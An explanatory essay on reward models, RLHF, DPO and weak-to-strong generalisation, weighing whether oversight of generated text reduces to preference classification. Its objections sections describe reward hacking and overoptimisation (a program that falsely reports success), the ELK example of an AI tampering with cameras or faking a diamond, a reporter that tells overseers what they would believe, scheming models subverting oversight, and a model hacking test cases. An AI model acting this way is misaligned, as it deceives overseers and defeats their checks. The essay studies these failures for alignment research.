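# Reward modeling as the link between weak-to-strong classification and the oversight of generated text

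## Reward models, preference labels and the weak-to-strong experiment

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a capable model, trained on a less capable model's labels, becomes more accurate than that model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted an experimental stand-in for the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that are better than they are at a task, which was then hard to study directly. Their example is a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the program does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), describes such code as very hard to understand even for experts.

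In most weak-to-strong experiments, the strong model reads a short text and learns to label it, for example as true or false. The model doesn't write anything, so it is not obvious why the results should bear on the supervision of code, essays or research.

Weak-to-strong classification is relevant to the oversight of generated text for two reasons. First, many of the questions people would want to ask about a million lines of code have yes-or-no answers. Burns and colleagues list several: whether a behaviour endangers human life, whether a statement is true, whether an output follows the user's instruction, and whether some code contains a backdoor. Second, developers already use a classifier when they train language models to write. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect human judgments on pairs of outputs, fit a classifier to those judgments, and then train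 the language model to produce outputs that the classifier scores highly.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error against a numerical reward, but for many tasks nobody can write that reward down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) studied tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. A person could in principle score every attempt, but training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so this would be impractical. The researchers instead showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They trained a neural network to predict the answers and used its predictions as the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions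 with its environment, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach the backflip.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to language models that summarise Reddit posts. They started with a model already trained to imitate human-written summaries, then followed three steps.

1. *Collect comparisons.* For each post they gathered summaries from several sources, among them the model in training, and paid people to pick the better of two. The model that generates the outputs and undergoes training is the policy. Whoever says which of two outputs is better, whether a person or another model, is the judge, and the record of one such verdict is a preference label. The team released 64,832 comparisons.
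2. *Train a reward model.* This is a second network, which takes a prompt and one output and returns a single number, the score. Its training target is to give the higher score to the output that the judge preferred.
3. *Optimise the policy.* The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more likely.

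No person judges the outputs during the third step. People come back only if the developers repeat the cycle with fresh comparisons. For this reason Stiennon and colleagues did not use the score alone as the reward. For a prompt x and an output y they used

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to the output, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from where it started. It encourages the policy to keep exploring varied outputs, and it holds the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned to score.

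Two years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied the same recipe to instructions of every kind and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the labels. To save time, each contractor ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt at once, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, and classification and question answering only about 18%. Most of the policy's training therefore consisted of writing free text, although the reward model was trained only to compare two finished texts.

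RLHF is no longer the only method developers use after a model's initial training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) places it beside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the output, such as by comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution. For tasks without such a check, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer source of reward called a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. A language model assesses the output against each criterion and combines the results into one score. Human comparisons still matter most where quality depends on judgement.

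### How a score becomes a classifier

The usual link between scores and preference labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Give each output a positive strength, and let the chance that one output beats another be its share of their combined strength. If the strength is the exponential of the score, as in the version that Christiano and colleagues used, the chance that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). Dividing above and below by exp(r₁) gives the form in which the model usually appears:

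P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a three-point lead gives about 95%. Elo chess ratings use the same principle to estimate the chance that one player beats another from the difference in their ratings.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded verdicts probable. If the judge preferred y_w and rejected y_l, the loss on that pair is

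loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

Suppose the two scores differ by two points. The loss is about 0.13 if the preferred output has the higher score and about 2.13 if the rejected output does. In the second case, training pushes the scores towards each other and eventually reverses their order.

The trained model as a whole takes a prompt and two outputs and returns the probability that the first output is better. This makes it a two-class classifier, and it is trained with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, explicitly describes the task as binary classification, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as logistic regression on reward differences.

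A reward model differs from other classifiers of pairs in that it computes a scalar score for each output. Developers build it by replacing a language model's last layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs one number. The network reads each output separately, together with the prompt, and the difference between the two scores determines the probability that one output is preferred to the other. Swapping the two outputs therefore changes a probability of 0.8 to exactly 0.2. Preferences also cannot be circular, because if A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C. A classifier that read both outputs together would guarantee neither property. A reward model can also score a single output, which the third step of RLHF requires because the policy needs a reward for each text it generates.

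The scores have no natural zero, since adding ten points to every output for a given prompt changes no probability. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shifted their scores after training so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. The natural test of a reward model is its pairwise accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which it gives the higher score to the output that the judge preferred. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that it is far from clear why a model of repeated matches between players should suit pairs of written responses. They defend its use by arguing that a reward model only has to put outputs in the right order, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. The right order is enough for pairwise accuracy but not quite enough for the third step, where the size of the difference between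 two scores determines how large a penalty the policy will incur to obtain the higher one, so two reward models with identical accuracy can produce different policies.

A preference label need not be all or nothing. Christiano and colleagues let people call two clips equally good, and recorded the tie as half a vote for each. In general, if the label gives a probability q that the first output is better and the reward model predicts p, the loss is

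−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)],

which reduces to the earlier formula when q is 1 or 0. The weak-to-strong experiments on preferences rely on this form.

In a preference dataset, the ground truth, meaning the labels that the experimenters treat as correct, consists of human judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that these are not ground truth in the sense that the labels of a mathematical dataset are. Two reasonable people may disagree, and a labeller may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If each contractor's verdict is treated as an independent draw, this means that no predictor could match a single contractor on more than about 84% of pairs. The team's reward models predicted the preferences of contractors whose labels were in the training data with 72.4% accuracy, and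 those of other contractors with 69.6% accuracy. An accuracy in the seventies can therefore be respectable on preference data, though it would look mediocre on a school science quiz.

### The weak-to-strong protocol

Burns and colleagues use a small model, the weak supervisor, in place of the human, and a larger model, the strong student, in place of the superhuman system. The student starts as a language model pretrained on a large amount of text but not trained to follow instructions.

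The experimenters divide the labelled training data into two halves. They train the weak supervisor on the first half, with ground-truth labels, then use its predictions to label the second half. If it labelled its own training examples, it could repeat memorised answers, and the labels would be better than its real ability warranted. For classification tasks, the labels are probabilities. For a preference pair, the supervisor scores both responses, and the sigmoid of the difference becomes the label, say 0.7 in favour of the first. The experimenters train the student, a larger model, on the second half with these labels instead of the true ones. They also train another copy of the larger model, the strong ceiling, on ground truth to find out how well the student could have done with better labels. They then give all three models the same test and mark it against ground truth.

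The student is trained to reproduce its supervisor's labels, so with unlimited data and a perfect fit it would copy the supervisor, mistakes included. The hope is that pretraining will help it avoid those mistakes. A model that can already write complicated code presumably has some internal grasp of whether code does what the user asked. The labels therefore don't have to teach it the task, only indicate which of the things it already knows is wanted, and labels with errors may be enough for that.

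Burns and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy on the test. Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of the test correctly, the student 62% and the ceiling 80%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, the student has closed 2 of them, and the PGR is 2/20, or 0.1. A student that matched the ceiling would have a PGR of 1, and one that did no better than its supervisor a PGR of 0. If the student fell to 58% the PGR would be −0.1. Because it is a ratio, the measure becomes erratic when the ceiling is hardly better than the supervisor, which is how Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, could report a PGR of 1537.5%.

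### The tasks in the 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues tested three kinds of task, using models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute.

The largest group is 22 public language benchmarks on subjects including ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and school science. The team converted those that were not already yes-or-no tasks. For example, a multiple-choice question with four candidate answers becomes a set of question-and-answer pairs, each labeled 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The student therefore learns to judge answers supplied to it. The team balanced the two classes so that guessing scores 50%.

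Chess puzzles are the only generative task of the three. The model receives the moves of a game up to some position and has to write the best next move. The supervisor's label is its single most likely move rather than a probability. The team used 50,000 puzzles to train the supervisor, another 50,000 for the student and 5,000 for the test. The task is generative only in a limited sense, because the output is one move of a few characters and the dataset records exactly one correct answer.

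The remaining task uses the preference data on which OpenAI trained ChatGPT's reward models. Each example contains a dialogue, two replies from the assistant, and a label for the reply that a person preferred. The replies are the kind of open-ended text that the oversight problem concerns, although the student only compares them. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but on the preference data, plain training on the supervisor's labels usually recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap.

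The team did not use reinforcement learning to train a policy against the resulting reward model on any of these tasks. They treated the reward model's accuracy as the goal.

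## The case that an accurate judge of outputs is enough to supervise generation

An accurate reward model helps developers supervise code and essays only if a policy trained against it writes good code and good essays. The reduction of oversight to classification is the claim that it will. On this view, developers can train an accurate preference classifier and optimise the policy against it instead of supervising generated outputs. The hard part of oversight is then a classification problem, so experiments on classifiers bear on it directly.

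The argument for the reduction has four steps.

1. People can express what they want from an output as comparisons between outputs.
2. A comparison is a binary label.
3. A strong student trained on a weak supervisor's binary labels can become more accurate than the labels.
4. A policy optimised against the resulting reward model inherits its judgement.

Most weak-to-strong experiments test only step 3. The other steps have to explain why the result matters for a model that writes.

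### How the argument developed

Christiano and colleagues already had steps 1, 2 and 4 in 2017. In their terms, a reward function generates a person's preferences if the person always prefers the clip with the higher total reward. Once that function has been recovered from the comparisons, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train a system to maximize it. To test this, the team hid the known scores of Atari games and simulated robot tasks from the learning system and had contractors compare clips instead. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough to learn most of the tasks. The contractors could see which clip was better, so the method did not need a student model more accurate than its labels.

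A year later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) turned the method into a general proposal for making AI systems do what their users intend. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* separates the two things to be learned: the reward model learns what to achieve, and the policy learns how to achieve it. The user then only evaluates outcomes and doesn't have to work out which of many actions produced them. Developers can examine the objective apart from the behaviour and plug in a more capable policy when one becomes available.

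The proposal rests on two stated assumptions. The first is that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy". The team support this by noting that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning has done well on other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, when it had enough labelled examples. The second is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The team concede that this fails for some tasks, such as answering yes-or-no questions, unless the user also wants an explanation. The same exception covers a judge who compares two outputs without explaining the choice, because that verdict is also a yes-or-no answer.

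For outputs that people cannot evaluate unaided, the team proposed recursive reward modelling, in which each trained model helps the user evaluate the next one's outputs. For example, a user training a model to write a fantasy novel would get help from an assistant that summarises the plot and checks how the characters develop. The team stressed that they were setting out research questions and could not guarantee success.

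Recursive reward modelling tries to improve the labels, whereas step 3, which entered the argument in 2023, accepts poor labels and relies on the student to generalise beyond them. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, by then at OpenAI, told Filan that he had originally wanted to avoid relying on such generalisation, because neural networks often behave badly on inputs unlike their training data and nobody understands why. He had planned to keep the unsupervised tasks as similar as possible to the supervised ones. Work led by his colleague Collin Burns suggested another approach, in which developers would supervise a reward model on easy tasks that they can judge with confidence, get it to generalise to harder tasks, and then train a policy against it. Such a reward model would predict "which answer would I prefer if I really knew what was going on here". Leike added that the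 team had not yet shown that this works.

Burns and colleagues published their experiments that December, with an appendix on how the results might help to align a superhuman model. Developers would first elicit a capability such as recognising security flaws in code. Ideally, it would be robust enough to turn into a reward model and safely optimise, but the team left the question of whether this is feasible to future work. At the other extreme, people could use the model as an oracle and question it by hand, which might help them towards a better solution even if the oracle were not entirely robust. The oracle would need only the first three steps, since nobody would train a policy against it.

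Leike stated the reduction most explicitly in a talk in July 2024, after he had moved to Anthropic. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) describes the problem he wants to solve as "a binary classification problem where we don't have access to the ground truth". His examples are which of two assistant responses is better, whether a statement is true, and whether a person came to harm during an AI agent's long series of actions. Developers can pay people to answer such questions for now, but he expects that people eventually won't be able to answer them.

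Leike argues that developers who lack ground truth can still measure progress using proxies for it. They can run a piece of code and see what happens, or pay more skilled experts for better labels, though neither will keep up as tasks become harder. They can also deliberately introduce a flaw into an output. The tampered version is most likely worse than the original, however good the original was, so the pair comes with a preference label that no judge had to supply. It is difficult to make these flaws resemble those that occur naturally. Leike also proposes training models to introduce flaws that are as subtle and as severe as possible.

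Leike most wants to use these methods on alignment research. People would judge, perhaps with AI assistance, whether a piece of research is good, and developers would use those judgments to train an automated researcher. Research is about as open-ended as generation gets, yet he proposes to supervise it by answering a yes-or-no question. He remains optimistic in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), although he lists several failures of early models trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to hack test cases.

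### From wishes to labels

Suppose a hospital wants a program to move its patient records to a new database. A policy writes two candidates, each many thousands of lines long. Program A moves every record. Program B has tidier documentation but silently drops the allergy list from files in an older format.

The hospital cannot write down a formula for a good migration program, but according to step 1 it doesn't need one, because someone who fully understood both programs would choose A. Leike and colleagues give a short argument that a suitable reward always exists. This reward is given exactly when a behaviour avoids all the problems the user is worried about. If any such behaviour exists, any optimal policy for this reward behaves acceptably. The argument is sound but weak, since it doesn't show that anyone could learn this reward from a practical number of labels, or that a reward model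 would generalise correctly to new behaviour. The team raise both points themselves.

Yes-or-no questions about a single output fit the same scheme. If the hospital asks whether a program is safe to run, a safe program ranks above an unsafe one. When there are several questions, the judge has to weigh them against one another, and people may disagree about the weights. Leike and colleagues set aside the question of whose preferences should count. Burns and colleagues likewise assume that developers can align a superhuman research model well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling hard questions about human values.

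Step 2, which turns the judge's verdict on the two programs into a single preference label, is the least controversial. A longer output makes the judge's work harder but doesn't change the form of the label, so the same reduction can apply to an essay, a code base or a quiz answer.

The label contains very little information and doesn't identify which of the many thousands of lines loses the allergy lists. Leike and colleagues see this as a sensible division of labour because the reinforcement learning algorithm, rather than the user, works out which parts of the behaviour earn the reward.

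The standard way of fitting a reward model already allows for a judge who makes mistakes, but it treats those mistakes as random noise. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, since people make some errors even when one option is far better. *B-Pref* points out that the Bradley–Terry fit does not use knowledge of the judge's systematic biases, which can lead to poor estimates of what the judge wants. Whether a judge's errors are random or systematic matters a great deal for step 3.

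### Why a student might judge better than its labels

Nobody at the hospital can read either program in full. Suppose the hospital's judge picks the better program in 65% of such pairs, and in this pair slightly favours B because of its documentation. A student that learned to copy the judge would also be right about 65% of the time and would favour B here.

Proponents of the reduction expect the student to outperform the judge because it already has the concept of a working program from pretraining, and the labels only have to pick out that concept from the others it could use to rank programs. Suppose the judge labels 10,000 pairs of programs and gets about 3,500 wrong at random. Ranking the programs by whether they do what the user asked will agree with about 6,500 of the labels. Ranking them by length, if length is unrelated to quality, will agree with about 5,000. Training moves the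 student towards the ranking that agrees with more labels. If the student adopts that ranking completely, it will also correctly rank the pairs the judge got wrong.

Burns and colleagues tested a simple version of this on a set of science questions. They flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as a weak model's, then trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal features. The classifier became substantially more accurate than its labels. They also built weak supervisors whose errors the student could reproduce exactly, and the student hardly improved on these. The calculation above therefore holds only if the judge's errors follow no pattern that the student can easily learn. For example, if the judge's preference for tidy documentation explains more of the labels than the quality of the programs does, the student will learn to reward documentation.

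The idea that a capable model needs less instruction is older than these experiments. In 2018, Leike and colleagues suggested that alignment might be easier for agents that have learned a broad range of real-world tasks, if those tasks require concepts close to what users intend, such as fairness and cooperation. Explaining a goal in terms of those concepts could take much less effort than teaching them from scratch. Leike later made a similar point about morality, telling Filan that GPT-4 could already set out moral arguments from different philosophical perspectives. He thought the remaining problem was how to extract this understanding and use it, for instance, as a reward signal.

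Leike also gave an example of a model generalising well beyond its labels. The fine-tuning data for InstructGPT were almost entirely in English, yet the model was very good at following instructions in other languages. But ChatGPT's training to refuse certain requests did not carry over to role-play prompts, where it helped with tasks it should have refused. Leike said he could not explain the difference. Without an explanation, it is hard to predict whether a reward model would generalise to long programs.

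In the 2023 experiments, the results on the 22 language benchmarks give the best support for step 3. The largest students often recovered more than half of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. Burns and colleagues also found some direct evidence that the largest models already had the relevant knowledge. On seven representative benchmarks, they put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt and did no further training. On many of these tasks, the largest models did about as well this way as they did with fine-tuning.

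People do these tasks well, and pretraining text contains many examples of them doing so. Burns and colleagues warn that this may make the knowledge artificially easy to elicit. Pretraining text has no examples of people reliably judging programs that are beyond human understanding, so a superhuman model's knowledge of their quality might be harder to elicit. The team therefore list as an assumption that the concepts people care about will be natural to future models, and that the models will extend them to new cases in ways people would endorse.

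### From a reward model back to a policy

Step 4 has a mathematical justification in an ideal case. As in the RLHF recipe, the policy π receives a score r for each output and pays a penalty of weight β for moving away from the original model π₀. For a single prompt x, its average reward is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))],

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. The averaged logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π₀. It measures how far one probability distribution is from another, is never negative, and is zero only when the two are identical.

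The best possible policy has an exact formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive as follows. Define a new distribution by multiplying the original probability of each output by an exponential of its score:

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

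r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Substitute this for r in the average reward. The terms in π₀ cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β Σ_y π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / π\*(y|x)).

The first term is the same for every policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of π from π\*, so the average reward is highest when π equals π\*. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this result to earlier work, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents it as the key idea behind their method.

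The best policy, like the preference probabilities, does not depend on where the scores have their zero. Adding a constant c(x) to every score for a prompt multiplies both exp(r(x, y)/β) and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), and the two factors cancel. Only differences between scores affect the best policy. For any two outputs,

π\*(y₁|x) / π\*(y₂|x) = [π₀(y₁|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] × exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β).

In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the judge prefers y₁, so the last factor is (p/(1 − p)) raised to the power 1/β. A classifier that gives the right probability for every pair therefore determines the best policy completely.

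In the hospital's case, suppose the original model is nine times as likely to write program B as program A. Suppose also that step 3 has worked and the reward model gives A a 90% chance of being better, or odds of nine to one. With β = 1, the best policy writes the two programs equally often. With β = 0.5, the reward model's odds are squared, and the policy writes A nine times as often as B. With β = 0.25, it writes A 729 times as often. Optimisation also amplifies wrong judgements. If step 3 had failed and the reward model had given B the 90%, the policy at β = 0.5 would write B 729 times as often as A.

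Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to remove the separate reward model. For any policy π, β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) can serve as a score. They put this score into the usual classification loss and trained the policy directly on the preference labels, a method they call direct preference optimisation (DPO). They also prove that restricting the score to this form loses no generality. If the original model gives every output some probability, then every group of reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone contains exactly one function of this form. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or improved on reinforcement learning in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

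DPO gives strong formal support for reducing supervision of generation to judging outputs, because it makes fitting a classifier and training a generator the same computation. It doesn't improve the labels, so a policy that perfectly fits a judge's mistaken preferences will generate what that judge preferred.

The ideal case also makes strong assumptions about training. The score differences must be correct for every output the policy could write, including outputs that were very rare in the original model and so are probably missing from the preference data. Training must also find the best policy. Leike and colleagues note that it may fail to do so even with a correct reward, for example because the policy explores too little, and they call the resulting discrepancy the reward-result gap. Burns and colleagues list the further assumption that either a small amount of optimisation will be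 enough for alignment or developers can make the elicited concepts robust to more optimisation. Several of the objections to the reduction concern how a real reward model differs from this ideal case.

### Ways to use a weakly supervised reward model

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (December 2023), Leike argues that either approach could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly. Scalable oversight is the family of methods that use AI to help people evaluate difficult outputs. Weak-to-strong training alone would turn unaided human labels into a strong reward model, and developers would train the policy against that model. He expects developers to combine the two approaches in practice and gives eight examples.

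- *Assisted comparisons:* people compare outputs with AI assistance, a strong model trains on their labels to become a reward model, and developers use it to train the policy. At the hospital, an assistant might point out that program B skips the older files before the judge decides.
- *Debate:* AI systems argue over an answer and people judge the debates. A strong model then learns to extend those judgements to new debates.
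- *Task decomposition:* developers split a task repeatedly until the parts can't be split further, and a weakly supervised reward model supervises the work on each part.
- *Stronger assistants:* developers apply weak-to-strong training to a policy instead of a reward model, then use this policy in scalable oversight.
- *The reverse order:* developers train a policy with scalable oversight first and apply weak-to-strong training to it afterwards.
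- *Filling gaps:* developers use scalable oversight where it works and rely on generalisation elsewhere, such as on tasks where evaluation is no easier than generation or where labels are scarce.
- *Checking the policy with a reward model:* developers train the policy with scalable oversight, then evaluate it with a reward model that learned from human labels by weak-to-strong training.
- *Checking the policy with people:* developers train the policy against a weakly supervised reward model, then see whether people can find problems in its behaviour when the same model assists them.

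Leike also roughly estimates how much the combination has to achieve. He wants to align models with up to about four orders of magnitude more effective pretraining compute than a human-level model. Plain weak-to-strong training might cover one of the four, and the relative ease of evaluation one or two more. Scalable oversight or other techniques would have to cover the remaining one or two. He calls the figure of four an educated guess with sizeable error bars.

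These proposals don't all depend on step 4. A reward model used only to evaluate a finished policy has to be accurate on that policy's outputs, but one used as a training target also has to stay accurate while training searches for outputs that it scores too highly. Leike acknowledged that his team had not yet studied how robust a weakly supervised reward model is to optimisation, and called it an important question.

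He also dislikes relying on generalisation where nobody can check the result, which he calls a "leap of faith". A superhuman model would probably understand when its developers were taking that leap, and this would be a natural moment for it to turn against them. He still considers weak-to-strong training extremely useful to developers who refuse to take the leap, since they could use it to validate a model trained another way or to reduce the number of labels that scalable oversight requires.

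## The objections, and which step each denies

Most of the objections to the reduction come from people who helped to develop it, and they concern steps 1, 3 and 4.

### Preferences may be unlike benchmark questions

Burns and colleagues end their paper with several open questions, including why plain training on weak labels worked so much better on language benchmarks than on reward modelling. Leike put more emphasis on this difference in his 2024 talk. He said he really cared about reward modelling and not much about the benchmark tasks, and that someone who saw only the benchmark results would expect the method to work a lot better than it does. People who hold this view accept that students can outperform their supervisors, but deny that success on science questions is good evidence of success on preference pairs. They conclude that researchers have to demonstrate step 3 separately for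 preferences.

Predicting preferences might differ from answering school science questions. A science question has one correct answer, and the student probably met something like it during pretraining. A preference combines many qualities, which people weigh differently. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, covers five features of style alone (formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structural coherence), and leaves out cultural context and the user's background. Labels that show only which response is better may fit many different rankings, and a weak supervisor's errors make it even harder to tell which ranking the judge had in mind.

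The objection is weaker for questions of fact. Whether code contains a backdoor is more like a benchmark question than a choice between two chat replies, so a developer who wants only a backdoor detector has more reason to trust the benchmark results. But training a policy usually requires a reward that covers everything people care about in an output. Later experiments address preferences directly. A 2026 post on Anthropic's alignment science blog describes separate tests for chat preferences, mathematics and code, and Le and colleagues study the effect of changing the preference data.

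### A test set is not a search

Even a very accurate reward model may be a poor target for optimisation, in which case step 4 fails. Its accuracy is an average over pairs of outputs already collected, whereas optimisation selects for whichever outputs the model scores highest.

Suppose that one in every thousand programs the hospital's policy might write contains a trick that earns a top score, such as printing a final report of success regardless of what happened to the records. A test set of 2,000 pairs would include about four of these programs, so the trick would lower the reward model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. If the hospital then samples 1,000 programs from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 1,000 contains the trick. With 10,000 programs it is almost certain, and the hospital will install a program that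 only appears to work. Researchers use the term overoptimisation for this pattern, in which the score keeps rising while the true quality of the outputs falls.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives an extreme example, in which an AI system controls a vault that holds a diamond. The system searches for sequences of actions whose predicted camera footage people would rate highly. Some of these sequences stop thieves, but others replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks just as good. People may correctly rate every plan they understand, but a powerful search will also find plans they don't understand. Installing more cameras to guard against the AI system itself might help for a while.

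*RMGAP* cautions that better results on a reward-model benchmark may not lead to a better policy. The usual defence is to penalize the policy for moving away from the original model, which limits optimization against the reward model.

### The student may learn to predict the judge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu mainly worry about a failure at step 3. In their example, the system that predicts the camera footage must in some sense represent the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't predict what the camera will show afterwards. Developers add a reporter, a component that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They train it on simple situations where people are confident about what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly in complicated ones.

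Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A *direct translator* expresses the prediction model's information about the diamond in human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after watching the footage. In the simple situations the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. Once a thief has left a convincing fake, the simulator reports that the diamond is safe, while the translator reports that it is gone. Mistakes in the training labels favour the simulator, since it reproduces them and the translator doesn't.

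A student trained on preference labels could fail in the same way, by learning which program the judge would choose instead of which program is better. Both give the same answer on the pairs that the judge gets right. But the hospital needs the student for the pairs that the judge gets wrong, and a student that simulates the judge perfectly will get all of those wrong too.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu find it plausible that training would produce an honest reporter rather than a simulator, but they want a method that works in the worst case, which is hard to find. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest that followed the report, discusses a proposal to favour reporters whose answers are sensitive to the prediction model's internal state. A simulator could pass this test by using the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the stories that fit the footage, then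 answering according to that story.

Students in current experiments don't copy their supervisors perfectly. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), a LessWrong post that shares its title with the OpenAI paper, compares such a student to someone who learns from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences can't predict the typos, and so learns a mostly corrected version of the book. Exact imitation can also take far more capacity than the imitated system has, just as emulating an old games console takes a much more powerful computer. But the post concludes that a strong enough student with enough data should eventually mimic its teacher.

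Burns and colleagues give another reason to expect more imitation in future. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so a superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what people will say. The students in their experiments had not been pretrained to imitate small language models. Success with a small model as supervisor may therefore overstate how well step 3 would work with a human judge.

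The pattern of the judge's errors matters as well as their number. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), unlabelled data can't show how those errors relate to the way the student learns. The theory covers linear learners and the experiments are all synthetic, but if it holds more widely, the hospital could not tell from its judge's 65% accuracy whether the labels were worth training on.

### Better labels instead of better generalisation

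Developers could instead improve the labels through scalable oversight. Ansh Radhakrishnan explains that scalable oversight, unlike weak-to-strong training, strengthens the judge until it is again more capable than the system, as is normal in machine learning.

Debate, AI critiques and task decomposition generally depend on two conditions. Evaluation must be easier than generation, and the help these methods give evaluators must keep improving as the system does. Leike's *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* reports some support for the first condition. In the InstructGPT work, the gap between contractors' ability to write outputs and their ability to evaluate them was equivalent to two to three orders of magnitude of pretraining compute.

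People who favour better labels don't trust step 3 on questions that nobody can check, so they try to secure step 1, in which people express what they want through comparisons. Even if developers had plenty of evidence from other settings and checked a few rare cases at enormous expense, they would still be extrapolating everywhere else, which Leike calls a "leap of faith". He would rather compare a model's claims with many other sources, including its answers to rephrased questions and the claims of copies trained by weak-to-strong methods. A model that passed enough of these checks would be either truthful or "an incredibly consistent liar", and such lying would take more capability with each added check.

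Radhakrishnan wants researchers to treat scalable oversight and weak-to-strong training as one research direction and combine them freely. In one of his proposals, a person splits a task into parts for a weaker model, and a stronger model learns to imitate the person and weaker model working together. Developers add noise to the labels, hoping the stronger model will learn something more robust than a simulation of its teachers. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) tests a simpler combination on science questions. A model with 7 billion parameters helps one with 1.8 billion produce better labels, and the larger model then trains on them.

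The two approaches may differ most if the strong model is scheming, meaning it deliberately subverts its developers' oversight. Radhakrishnan suggests a test in which a red team supplies copies of the model that try to undermine a method, and the developers must show the method still works. He thinks the test is probably too harsh on many weak-to-strong techniques, but he doesn't see how anyone could currently gain much confidence that they work on scheming models. A commenter on his post expects that some oversight methods could pass the test but no weak-to-strong technique could.

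He also proposes a way to postpone the problem. Designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as difficult as alignment research, but people have made more progress on it and can supply better labels. Developers could train a system on hard subjects such as this one and rely on the system to generalise to alignment research. They would still depend on generalisation, but from one subject to another rather than from unreliable labels to correct answers.

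### People who hold several views at once

These positions are compatible, and many researchers hold more than one. Christiano led the 2017 work that supplied steps 1, 2 and 4, then co-wrote the report that introduced the human simulator. Burns and colleagues raise the first three objections against their own results and describe generalisation as complementary to scalable oversight.

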